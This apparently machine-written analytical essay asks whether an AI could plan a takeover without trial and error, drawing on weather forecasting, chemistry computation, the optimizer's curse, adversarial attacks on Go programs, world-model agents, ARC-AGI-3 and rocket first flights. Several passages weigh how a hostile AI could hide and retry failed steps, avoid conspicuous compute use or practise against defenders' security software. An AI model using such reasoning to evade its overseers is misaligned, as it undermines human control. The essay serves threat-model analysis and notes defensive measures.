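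Forecasters can predict even further ahead if they give up more detail. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It performed about as well as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from two weeks to two months ahead, and beat it on several measures in weeks five and six. A farmer could use such a forecast to learn that a month will probably be dry, but not whether it will rain on a particular day.

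Machine-learned models have weaknesses that matter when an AI plans for unfamiliar situations. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that these models have trouble forecasting extremes more severe than any in their training data. The models can also depend on flaws in that data. ECMWF (2026) reports that improving its estimate of the current state of the atmosphere made its machine-learned forecasts significantly worse, and that they recovered only after retraining. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine leading models for a simulated year and found that some became unstable, drifted away from realistic conditions or failed to reproduce the seasons.

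The two-week limit may be too low. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) searched for starting conditions that would make forecasts by GraphCast, another machine-learned model, match the weather that followed. With these adjustments, the forecasts stayed better than ordinary ones for 33 days. However, the search used the weather that the forecasts were supposed to predict. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by at most 21 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for GraphCast at ten days. Many of the adjustments must therefore have compensated for faults in GraphCast. Good starting conditions do exist for GraphCast, but it is unknown whether anyone could find them without knowing the outcome.

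### The cost of an exact answer

Many useful questions about molecules and materials have answers that don't depend on tiny differences in the starting state, but those answers are hard to compute. Physicists have known the equation that governs electrons since 1926, but electrons repel one another, so a simulation cannot follow them one at a time. It has to store a number for every possible arrangement of all of them. If a crude grid divides each dimension of space into 10 points, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, two electrons have a million possible arrangements, and each further electron multiplies that number by 1,000.

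titotal took up this problem in a sequel to the post about the falling apple. The smallest unit of table salt has 28 electrons, so an exact simulation on this grid would have to store 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer ways of storing the arrangements can do much better for particular molecules, but nobody has a method that stays exact and affordable for all of them.

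The most popular approximation, *density functional theory* (DFT), uses the density of electrons at each point in space instead of their joint arrangements. In principle, this is enough to find a system's lowest energy exactly. But nobody knows a usable exact formula for the term that describes how electrons affect one another beyond simple repulsion, so physicists have to approximate it.

titotal illustrates the consequences with the *band gap*, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED, among other things. The simplest form of DFT often gives a band gap less than half the true one. A more expensive method called GW comes much closer, but in a comparison titotal cites it was still wrong by 7 per cent for calcium oxide and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. titotal also estimates how long each method would take, assuming that a 128-core computer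 needs one minute for the simple calculation on 100 outer electrons:

| Outer electrons | Simple DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

These times grow only as the third and fourth powers of the number of electrons, far more slowly than the time for the exact calculation. The last entry is still too long for a planner to wait.

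titotal then applies the argument to the biotechnology scenario in *AGI Ruin*, dividing it into five steps and guessing which ones an AI could get right within a few tries and with almost no experiments. Persuading laboratories to help seems feasible. Using a first generation of tiny machines to build a second might be feasible too, because mistakes there would cost little. titotal doubts the other three steps, which are designing the first machines, making a weapon that works on every human body, and coordinating its use across the planet. titotal puts the chance that at least one step is out of reach above 99 per cent.

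That figure rests on admitted guesses about a single plan, which titotal doubts a real AI would choose. The band-gap example is also demanding, because it requires 1 per cent accuracy for any material, including ones nobody has made. A designer who is free to choose the material can use silicon and look up its band gap in a reference book. titotal describes a more typical use of simulation, in which researchers discard most candidate materials after a rough calculation, discard more after a slower one, and make only the few that remain. This can greatly reduce the number of experiments, though some are still needed.

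Machine learning has since made many of these calculations much faster. In 2025, Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. A neural network trained on such data can predict the force on each atom from the atoms' positions, roughly 10,000 times faster than DFT. Meta's UMA models, from the same year, were trained on about half a billion structures, including molecules, crystals and catalysts.

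titotal had pointed out that networks trained on DFT results can be no more accurate than DFT. Microsoft's Skala, also from 2025, tries to fix DFT itself by learning the missing term from a large set of more accurate and much more expensive calculations. It predicts the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms about as accurately as chemists usually require. Success on small molecules doesn't guarantee success on large or unusual structures, though. Long simulations are also still slow, because each step typically covers about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so a single millisecond takes about a trillion steps.

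Most of the training data for these models came from computer calculations, so an AI with enough processors could produce more without laboratory work. But the computing involved might attract attention. Generating the Open Molecules 2025 dataset took about six billion processor-hours, equivalent to nearly 700,000 processor cores running for a year. titotal writes that engineers would probably delete a system that spent half its computing power on modelling proteins, or investigate why it was so slow and discover the plot.

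An experiment can also replace a calculation. A planner that lacks the computing power to calculate the band gap of zinc oxide can measure it in a sample instead. Limits on computing will therefore often leave a plan possible but increase the number of experiments it needs.

### Problems that are hard in the worst case

Some critics make a broader argument from the theory of computation. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that stays manageable as the cases get bigger, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Many planning, routing and scheduling problems are NP-hard. One commenter on LessWrong argues that an AI would therefore have to settle for approximate solutions, which sometimes fail, and would still need to experiment.

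But a problem is NP-hard because of its worst cases, and the cases that matter to a planner may be much easier. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points, is NP-hard. Yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points in a chip layout and proved it was the shortest. When the shortest route would take too long to find, a good one will often do. If a direct path is never longer than a detour, one method guarantees a route at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest.

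Predicting how a protein folds is NP-hard in some simplified models, but many real proteins fold within seconds, and AlphaFold predicts many of their shapes well. Evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably, so natural proteins are probably not the hardest cases.

An approximate solution may fail, sometimes in ways the planner can't foresee. Some problems are also hard because people designed them to be. Cryptographers look for problems that are hard in typical cases, and an almost correct key won't open a well-encrypted file. A plan that requires breaking such encryption might be out of reach, but the planner could look for a way to get the key from someone who has it.

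### Keeping to predictable systems

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger acknowledges that professional players don't try to predict long series of bounces. They catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. A critic on LessWrong argues that this refutes his conclusion about skill, because his calculation describes a ball that nobody is controlling. The critic imagines a choice between an action with completely unpredictable results and one that always earns the maximum reward. The best player always chooses the second and never needs to understand the first. A player might also put a magnet under the board, or make frequent small corrections to keep the ball on course.

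People have built many systems to be predictable. Digital circuits are almost the opposite of chaotic, because each component restores a slightly wrong voltage to a clean 0 or 1, so small errors disappear before they can grow. A planner that uses software, standard parts and routine procedures benefits from the effort their makers put into reliability.

Averages are often predictable even when details are not. Nobody can follow every molecule in a tyre for long, but a gauge can measure their combined pressure, and a simple law predicts how that pressure will rise as the tyre warms up. Heninger and Johnson accept this for relatively simple chaotic systems, but add that in some systems the averages themselves change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

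Averages help most with plans that have many independent parts. If a plan has a thousand parts that each work 90 per cent of the time, and it needs only 800 of them, it will almost certainly succeed. But a plan with twenty steps that must all work, each with the same 90 per cent chance, will succeed only about 12 per cent of the time. A planner can improve its odds by adding backups, as long as a single mistake would not make them all fail.

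Human defenders face the same limits on measurement and computing as an AI does. As another commenter in the pinball discussion puts it, an AI "doesn't need to beat physics, it just needs to beat humans". If neither side can forecast a market or a storm, that inability doesn't by itself give humans an advantage. But the limits may hinder an AI more if its first real attempt must succeed, because it needs to know beforehand that its whole plan will work, while the defenders may only need the plan to fail at one point.

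Chaos and the amount of computation needed rule out some plans and make others less reliable, but there might still be a plan for gaining power that depends only on predictable systems. Those who think a first attempt could succeed have not yet described such a plan in full. The hardest part to work out would be how people respond, since a plan can't avoid people the way it can avoid pinball tables and storms.

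## Planning inside an imperfect model

A planner that keeps to predictable systems will still be slightly wrong about them, because its world model is built from limited data and leaves things out. These errors may be too small to notice in any one prediction, but they build up over a long plan. A planner that searches through many plans also tends to pick ones that look better in its model than they would turn out in reality.

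### How small errors add up

The standard result on this subject is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. It applies to any process that moves in steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is below 1. We can read γ as the chance that the process continues after each step. If γ is 0.99, the process lasts 100 steps on average, so a planner can expect to earn at most 100.

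Suppose the model's probability for any event in the next step is always within ε of the true probability. (Statisticians call this a *total variation* distance of at most ε.) For any given way of choosing actions, the predicted total reward then differs from the real one by at most

γε / (1 − γ)²

The length of the process counts twice in this formula, because every step adds a chance of error and each error can spoil all later rewards. If ε is 1 per cent and the process lasts 10 steps on average, the limit is 0.9 out of a possible 10. With an average of 100 steps, the limit is 99 out of a possible 100, which guarantees almost nothing.

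The lemma overstates the possible error in long plans. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it counts the same failure repeatedly, as if a prediction that was already completely wrong could go wrong again. Their corrected limit is about 0.83 for the shorter process and 50 for the longer one. They use an example with two states to prove that no tighter limit is possible. In one version, a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks and nothing afterwards. If the model implies that the machine never breaks, but it has a 1 per cent chance of breaking at each step, the planner expects 100 and gets 50 on average.

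The same reasoning applies to the predictions themselves. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of departing from the prediction, a 100-step prediction stays exact about 37 per cent of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. Cutting the error to 0.1 per cent per step raises the figure to 90 per cent. (In a chaotic system, a small departure would also grow after it happened.)

A wrong prediction doesn't always make a plan fail. If a planner expects a delivery on Tuesday and it comes on Wednesday, the plan may still work. The lemma describes the worst case, in which every error falls where it does the most damage. A good plan leaves room for error, and a planner can often tell which predictions the plan depends on.

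Lobel and Parr show that when a planner uses its model to choose between plans, its choice can be worse than the truly best plan by as much as twice the limit above. This is because the model may undervalue the best plan and overvalue the chosen one.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A planner can easily overvalue the plan it chooses. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision-maker who always chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect that option to fall short of its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and when there are many options, the highest estimate is usually at least somewhat too high.

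Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that each have a 50 per cent chance of success. Its estimates are right on average but have a standard error of 10 percentage points, so about two-thirds of them fall between 40 and 60 per cent. The best-looking plan will appear to have about a 75 per cent chance of success, although its real chance is 50 per cent.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the formula for any number of options, assuming that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Applied to these plans, it gives the following averages:

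| Plans compared | Apparent chance of success of the best-looking plan | Real chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 100 | 75% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 50% |

A faster planner can compare more plans, but here the extra comparisons only make it more confident.

The example is deliberately harsh, because no plan is better than any other. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values differ. The original figures for this case were much too low, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. When the options are one standard error apart, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.54 standard errors (originally printed as 0.22), and the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. When they are three standard errors apart, the average shortfall drops to 0.07 and the choice is right 98 per cent of the time. The curse is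 therefore much weaker when one plan is far better than the rest.

The disappointment also shrinks if the plans share the same errors. If every plan assumes that a certain alarm is switched off, a mistake about the alarm raises all the estimates together and doesn't favor any one plan. But all the plans may then fail for the same reason.

Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards what one would have expected before doing the analysis. If the plans' real chances do vary, with a typical spread of 10 points around 50 per cent, and the typical error in the estimates is also 10 points, the right correction is to halve each estimate's distance from 50. The best-looking of 100 plans will appear to have a chance of about 85 per cent, which the correction lowers to 68. Searching was still worthwhile, because a plan picked at random would have a chance of only 50 per cent.

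A superintelligence would presumably know all this and make the correction. But the correction would only improve its estimate of the plan's chance of success, without raising that chance. The correction also requires knowing how good such plans usually are, and Ben-Haim asks where those probabilities would come from. A company that has drilled a hundred oil wells can look at its records, but nobody has a record of attempted AI takeovers.

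### When a search finds the model's mistakes

The optimizer's curse can arise from random errors alone, but the errors of a learned world model are often systematic, and a search can steer towards them. Researchers have repeatedly met this problem in *reinforcement learning*, a training method in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. If a simulated wall has a gap that the real wall lacks, a program trained in the simulator may learn to drive through it. Researchers call this *model exploitation*, though the program need not know that it is exploiting anything.

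*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the idea precisely. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A model is exploitable if one policy earns more than another in the model but less in reality. The paper proves that if the planner may choose among all possible policies, including ones that change over time, the model is exploitable unless it ranks every pair of policies correctly or rates them all the same. A useful but imperfect model therefore cannot limit its errors to rating unequal policies as equal.

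Planning in a model may still work despite this result. The reversed pair might be two terrible policies that no planner would consider, and a planner with a good enough plan doesn't need to rank the others perfectly. The paper also uses Lobel and Parr's limit to derive a "safe horizon", a plan length within which any reversal must be small. That length depends on the model's accuracy, which the planner may not know.

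Very strong planners can have flaws of this sort without anyone noticing, as happened in the game of Go. A Go program has a perfect model of the rules, but it can't follow every line of play to the end, so it relies on a neural network to judge which positions are good. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find mistakes in this judgement. It beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in more than 97 per cent of games, even when KataGo's settings made it far stronger than any human. Though the attacking program did not play Go well by ordinary standards, it won by leading KataGo into serious blunders.

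The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never played, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help. Versions of KataGo that had trained against such attacks still had the weakness. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested further defences, including a different kind of neural network and repeated rounds of training against new attackers. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers could still win.

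The Go results suggest that a system far better than humans at planning can still have weaknesses humans could exploit, but they do not show that people could find one in time. Wang and colleagues had a copy of KataGo and could let their attacker practise against it for as long as they liked, while KataGo did not adapt. Defenders who first met a hostile AI during its first real attempt would have no such practice. But an AI with a copy of the defenders' security software could practise against it to find weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

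### Staying close to the data

A planner that can't repair its model can avoid relying on the parts most likely to be wrong. Researchers call this *pessimism*. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, applied it to programs that learn from a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect any more. They note that a model gets less accurate as a plan moves away from the situations in its data, and that an ordinary search may exploit the places where the model is wrong. Their method therefore subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

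penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

The number λ sets how cautious the planner is. If λ is 1, an action with a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 6 scores 4, which is lower than the 6 scored by an action with a predicted reward of 7 and an uncertainty of 1. Yu and colleagues prove that a policy's total penalised reward is never higher than what it would really earn on average, as long as the uncertainty figure is at least as large as the model's actual error.

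That condition is hard to check. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), programs usually measure uncertainty by training several models on the same data and seeing how much their predictions disagree. But models that learn from the same data can make the same mistake. For instance, models trained on the records of the valve and pump might all wrongly predict that the valve starts the pump, and their agreement would make the prediction look reliable.

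Pessimism also makes the planner reject some of its best plans. A good new plan and a plan that works only because of an error in the model can look alike, since the model predicts a high reward for both in situations the data do not cover. Yu and colleagues wanted their method to go somewhat beyond the data, because the people who made the recordings may not have performed the task well, or may have been doing a different task. Their penalty allows a few risky steps if the reward is large enough, whereas a similar method called MOReL cuts a plan off as soon as its uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues' method did better than earlier methods in two simulated tasks that required behaviour beyond the recordings.

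No data cover an AI takeover as a whole, so a very pessimistic planner would never attempt one, even if it wanted power. It could still build a plan from familiar parts, such as buying equipment, writing software and persuading people one at a time, but its model would be least reliable in predicting how those parts work together.

Researchers have looked for ways to be less pessimistic. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) drops the explicit penalty and instead trains the policy in many models that all fit the data, while limiting how far the policy's behaviour can drift. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) use human judgments to repair the model itself. People compare imagined sequences of events and pick the more realistic one, for example by rejecting a sequence in which a falling ball stops in mid-air. This worked in several small simulated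 tasks, but it relies on intuitions about everyday physics that would not help much with an unfamiliar molecule. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) keeps its final policy cautious but uses some interaction with the real environment to improve the model, which brings back trial and error.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

The best demonstration of how far an agent can get without practice comes from the video game Minecraft. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent whose task was to find a diamond. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The player has to gather wood, make a series of increasingly good tools, and dig deep underground.

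The researchers first trained a neural network on 2,541 hours of recorded human play to predict the next video frames from the player's actions. They then trained the agent by reinforcement learning inside those predictions. It started from a recorded scene, chose actions, and learned from the predicted results. The agent did not play the real game until the test, which was 1,000 hour-long games, each starting in a new random world with no equipment.

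Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of the games and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent. It found a diamond in 0.7 per cent, or about seven games. These were first attempts because the agent had no earlier live games to learn from. Practice in imagination improved its results over what it had achieved by only imitating the recordings. A rival agent trained by imitation alone made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of its games, even though it was based on Gemma 3, a general model that had learned from far more text and images.

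The success rates also show that an agent can be good at each step and still usually fail at a long chain of them. A plan that works 0.7 per cent of the time would please an actor that could tolerate hundreds of failures, but it would be a terrible plan for an actor with a single attempt.

The agent also had a lot of help. The recordings showed people performing the same tasks. The researchers told the agent which sub-task to attempt at each stage, so it did not have to work out that diamonds require an iron pickaxe. They also used a form of pessimism, a training term that kept the agent's behaviour close to that of the human players. Dreamer 4 therefore shows that an agent can become better than its examples at a known task without practice, but not that it could invent a new kind of plan this way.

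Hafner and colleagues tested the world model separately by letting a person play inside it. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 of 16 in the best earlier model they tested. But the model took only the last 9.6 seconds into account, and objects the player was carrying sometimes turned into something else.

One of their experiments tested whether a model could predict the effects of actions in places where it had been trained only on video. Minecraft has two regions, the Nether and the End, that look nothing like the ordinary world. When the researchers left out all video of these regions, the model predicted the Nether poorly. When they included the video but not the players' mouse and keyboard actions, it did much better, achieving 76 to 80 per cent of the accuracy gain it would have made with the actions included. The model had learned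 what actions do in the ordinary world and could apply this to the new regions. A planner might similarly combine general skill with passive observation of a new target, provided that actions have much the same effects there.

An earlier version of Dreamer learned by playing the game live. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every agent the researchers trained this way found diamonds within 100 million steps. The results are hard to compare, since the older agents had simpler controls and needed to find a diamond only once during training. But live play exposed errors in their models, and they succeeded without human recordings.

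### From simulators to real machines

Minecraft is a computer program, so Dreamer 4's model only had to imitate software. Robots face the *sim-to-real gap*, the loss of performance when a skill developed in simulation is used on the real system. Simulations leave out the delay in a real motor's response and the variation in friction across a real floor.

A common remedy is to train the robot in thousands of slightly different simulations, with varying weights, frictions and delays. A robot that copes with all of them may also cope with the real world. OpenAI used this method in 2019 to train a robotic hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube without practising on the physical hand, though it failed on most of the hardest scrambles. Like the over-engineering that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, this method helps only with differences that the engineers have foreseen.

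Often a small amount of real experience is more useful than further variations. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich reported that Swift, an autonomous racing drone, had beaten three champion human pilots. They trained it mainly in simulation, then flew it on the real course, measured where the simulator had been wrong, and retrained it with the corrections. A few flights were enough because the simulator already had the basic physics right. This supports the claim that a good model greatly reduces the number of trials a planner needs. But these trials were rehearsals of the race itself, and an actor that has to hide its purpose might not be able to arrange such rehearsals.

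Hafner and colleagues also trained their world model on videos of robots. People could steer an imagined robot arm to pick up objects or flip a bowl, and the results looked realistic. The researchers did not test whether a skill learned in that model would work on a real arm.

### Correcting course along the way

Swift checked its position many times a second and steered accordingly, rather than following a fixed flight path. Dreamer 4 likewise chose each action after seeing the latest image from the game. Both used a *closed-loop plan*, which the planner revises after each observed result. An *open-loop plan* is fixed in advance and carried out without revision.

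An actor that hasn't practiced a plan can still use feedback while carrying it out. Someone driving through a strange city hasn't rehearsed the route, but can watch the road and correct wrong turns. Critics are right that a long open-loop plan, one carried out without feedback, would almost certainly fail in an unfamiliar setting. But a capable actor would have little reason to use one if it could see what was happening.

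Feedback stops small errors from adding up. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, a 100-step prediction is entirely correct only 37 per cent of the time. A planner that checks the real situation every 10 steps and then makes a new prediction only needs to predict 10 steps at a time. Each of those predictions is correct 90 per cent of the time, and when one fails, the planner finds out at the next check and can change the rest of the plan.

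Feedback also lets the actor retry failed steps. If a plan has 20 steps that must all succeed, each with a 95 per cent chance, and the actor gets only one try at each, the plan succeeds 36 per cent of the time. If the actor can retry each failed step once without anyone noticing, both tries at a step fail only 0.25 per cent of the time, and the plan succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

On average only one of the 20 steps fails at the first try, so the actor gains all this from hiding and repairing about one failure. But the calculation assumes that every try is independent of the others. If a step failed because a password had changed, the same password will fail again. The figures below show how much depends on such details:

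| Conditions | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| No retries | 36% |
| One retry per step, with a 95% chance of success | 95% |
| One retry per step, with a 50% chance of success | 60% |
| As in the second row, but five of the steps are irreversible | 75% |
| As in the second row, but half of all failures alert somebody who stops the plan | 59% |

A planner can't retry an irreversible step, such as sending a threat, releasing a weapon or openly disobeying an order. A careful planner would leave such steps as late as possible and use reversible ones to check its assumptions first. But the first real attempt to take power is itself a step that the planner is unlikely to get to repeat. Closed-loop planning therefore helps more with the preparations than with the open contest that follows.

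Feedback can still help during the contest if the actor observes and reacts faster than its opponents. But it is useful only if it arrives in time and the actor has something else to try. An actor that has just lost access to its computers can't revise its plan. People also adjust to what they see, so the actor's situation may get worse between one observation and the next.

Judging by the table, defenders seem to gain more from catching failures than from preventing every step from working. In the example, alarms that catch half of all failures reduce the plan's chance of success from 95 to 59 per cent, even though each step is as easy as before.

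### Learning unfamiliar games by acting

Closed-loop planning raises the question of how many observations an AI needs before it understands something new. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, released a benchmark that measures this. The benchmark, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), consists of short computer games that the foundation's staff invented. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and can take a handful of actions, but gets no instructions. The player has to work out what the actions do, what the goal is, and how to reach it.

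The Foundation scores each completed level by dividing the number of actions a typical successful human takes by the number the AI takes, then squaring the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1 per cent for that level. Later levels count for more because they combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones. The AI can reason for any length of time between actions without lowering its score.

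The benchmark is unusually relevant to the dispute about trial and error because it penalises experiments but not thinking. Thinking alone helped the models available at launch very little. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent, although at least two out of ten ordinary people had completed each game the first time they played it.

By September 2026 the results were very different. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one test set-up and 99.9 per cent in another. Each set-up connects the model to the game through a program called a *harness*, which passes it the current grid and sends back its action. The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning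 between requests, and condenses the history when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When Astra kept its memory, it did almost equally well however much it reasoned, but it did far worse with only its notes, even at maximum effort. An agent that loses track of what it learned from its experiments must repeat them or guess, and extra reasoning can't fully make up for that.

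ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, because it gives every model the same interface. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent, which came from a different harness, with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement. The 99.9 per cent score is arguably more relevant to what an AI could do in practice, since an actor planning to take power would use whatever memory it could get.

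Astra also learned quickly. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about 52 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now finds that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. Before the launch, it had expected AIs to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could solve the games.

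Astra used something like a world model in its recorded games. It wrote the rules of each game in its own compact notation, which it used to plan sequences of moves. In a separate test where it could write and run programs, it built a navigation program for a maze game, then added rules for combat and patrol movements. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened, a very simple form of closed-loop planning.

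These results favour the claim that a capable AI would need few experiments over the claim that it would need none, because Astra still had to act to learn the rules. It only halved the number of actions, which is modest beside the hundredfold saving in experiments that *Think Twice* suggested. But the score includes the moves any player needs to finish a level as well as those spent finding out how the game works, so the saving in exploration alone may be much larger than half.

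ARC Prize warns that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one observation can be enough to learn what an action does there, and nothing changes until the player acts. The designers made sure that people could solve each game within about 20 minutes, using only basic ideas such as objects, shapes and simple physics. There is no guarantee that anyone can understand an unfamiliar organism or institution that quickly.

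Mistakes are also easy to recover from. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that a player who loses can restart the level with a single action. An agent can therefore test a dangerous-looking square by stepping on it. The patrols in the maze game also follow the same rules after a restart, whereas human guards who had just caught an intruder would probably change their rounds.

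## First attempts in engineering and biology

Engineers and drug developers cannot undo a failure the way a player of ARC-AGI-3 can by restarting a level. When a design based on theory and simulation fails, they lose a rocket, a batch of chips or several years of clinical work, so they have kept fairly good records of how often first attempts succeed.

The first use of a whole machine is rarely the first use of its parts. A new rocket may carry engines that have already flown on another rocket, so reaching orbit on its first launch is weaker evidence for planning without practice than it looks.

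### Atomic bombs

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 is probably the most famous machine to work on its first use. It had a simple "gun-type" design, and nobody had set off a complete one before. The Nagasaki bomb relied on implosion, which the physicists trusted much less, so they detonated an implosion device in the New Mexico desert in July, in the Trinity test.

Engineers and physicists had tested parts of the gun-type bomb separately. Engineers had fired its mechanism many times with harmless substitutes for the enriched uranium, and physicists had measured how small amounts of the real material behaved. The designers also accepted wasting most of the uranium in exchange for predictable behaviour. They could hardly have tested the complete bomb first, because there wasn't enough enriched uranium for a second one.

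Before the Trinity test, the physicists bet on how powerful the explosion would be. Their guesses ranged from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT, and Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, chose 300 tons. The actual yield was about 21,000 tons. The implosion design worked the first time too, but its designers could not have guaranteed that beforehand.

The laboratory abandoned a third design, a gun-type plutonium bomb, in 1944, after measurements showed that the first plutonium from a reactor behaved differently from the tiny samples available earlier and that the bomb would fail. Nobody had predicted this from theory in time to save the effort. The physicists found the problem without building the bomb, but they needed a sample of the new material to do it.

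Eight countries have openly tested nuclear weapons, and by most accounts only North Korea's first test, in 2006, fell far short of its planned power. That record is impressive, but the later programmes knew that a bomb was possible, and the first Soviet bomb copied the Nagasaki design from stolen plans. Even experienced designers could still make large errors. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, an American hydrogen bomb released the equivalent of about 15 million tons of TNT instead of the predicted 6 million, because its designers had assumed that one ingredient of the fuel would contribute almost nothing.

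### New rockets

Half of brand-new rockets failed on their first flight between 1990 and about 2013, according to *Maiden flights are becoming more reliable*, an analysis by Seradata, which keeps a database of launches. Only three of the ten that first flew after 2000 failed, but with so few flights, a true failure rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent could plausibly have produced that result.

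Rockets in regular service are much more reliable. *Satellite statistics*, on the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's website Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 395 failures in 7,012 attempts to reach orbit, or 5.6 per cent. That figure includes all the first flights and the many failures of the late 1950s. An article in The Space Review points out that those early years are a poor guide to modern rockets, because almost nobody then knew how to build a launcher.

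On recent first flights, the parts that failed were often ones that engineers could not test properly on the ground. Payload's *Q1 2025 Global Orbital Launch Attempts by Country* (2025) describes the first launch of Blue Origin's New Glenn as near-flawless, except that the booster's engines did not relight for landing. Another company's rocket had carried the same engine model to space a year earlier, but relighting it on a falling booster was new. Blue Origin landed a New Glenn booster on its second attempt, in November 2025. Europe's Ariane 6 also reached orbit on its first flight, in 2024, but a small power unit in its upper stage shut down during the weightless part of the mission. Ground tests cannot reproduce weightlessness for long.

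Ground tests catch many faults. In January 2026 a first-stage tank for Rocket Lab's new Neutron rocket failed under pressure, and New Space Economy reports that the company postponed the first flight until at least the end of the year. Other companies run out of attempts. ABL raised more than $500 million, lost its first rocket in 2023, and left the launch business the following year (Kulu 2025, *Small Launchers*).

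SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit in 2008, and the three causes are instructive:

| Flight | What went wrong | What the engineers had missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | A fuel leak caught fire | A small aluminium nut had corroded in the sea air at the launch site |
| 2007 | Fuel sloshed about until the upper stage lost control | Their simulations included sloshing, but not the knock the stage received at separation |
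| 2008 | The first stage bumped into the second | A new engine kept pushing weakly after shutdown, which air pressure had hidden in ground tests |

After the third failure, SpaceX lengthened the pause before the stages separated, and the next rocket flew successfully eight weeks later. The failed flight had shown that the pause was too short, which years of analysis had missed.

Engineers can sometimes get the first flight right despite such gaps. The Space Shuttle carried two astronauts on its first trip to orbit, in 1981, with no earlier unmanned flight. During re-entry, a flap that kept the nose at the right angle had to move about twice as far as engineers had predicted. The Shuttle survived because the flap had room to move that far and the autopilot kept adjusting it. Over-engineering and closed-loop control, the two remedies from earlier sections, made up for an error in the model.

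### What a simulated rocket leaves out

The journalist Timothy B. Lee uses rockets to argue that an AI couldn't reach superhuman skill by practising in simulation. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, he points out that nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the makers of a simulator must choose what to leave out. To choose well, they need to know how rockets fail. But engineers can usually prevent the failures they know about in the real rocket, and the simulator is likely to leave out the failures nobody has thought of. An AI that designs a perfect rocket in the simulator has therefore solved an easier problem than designing a real one.

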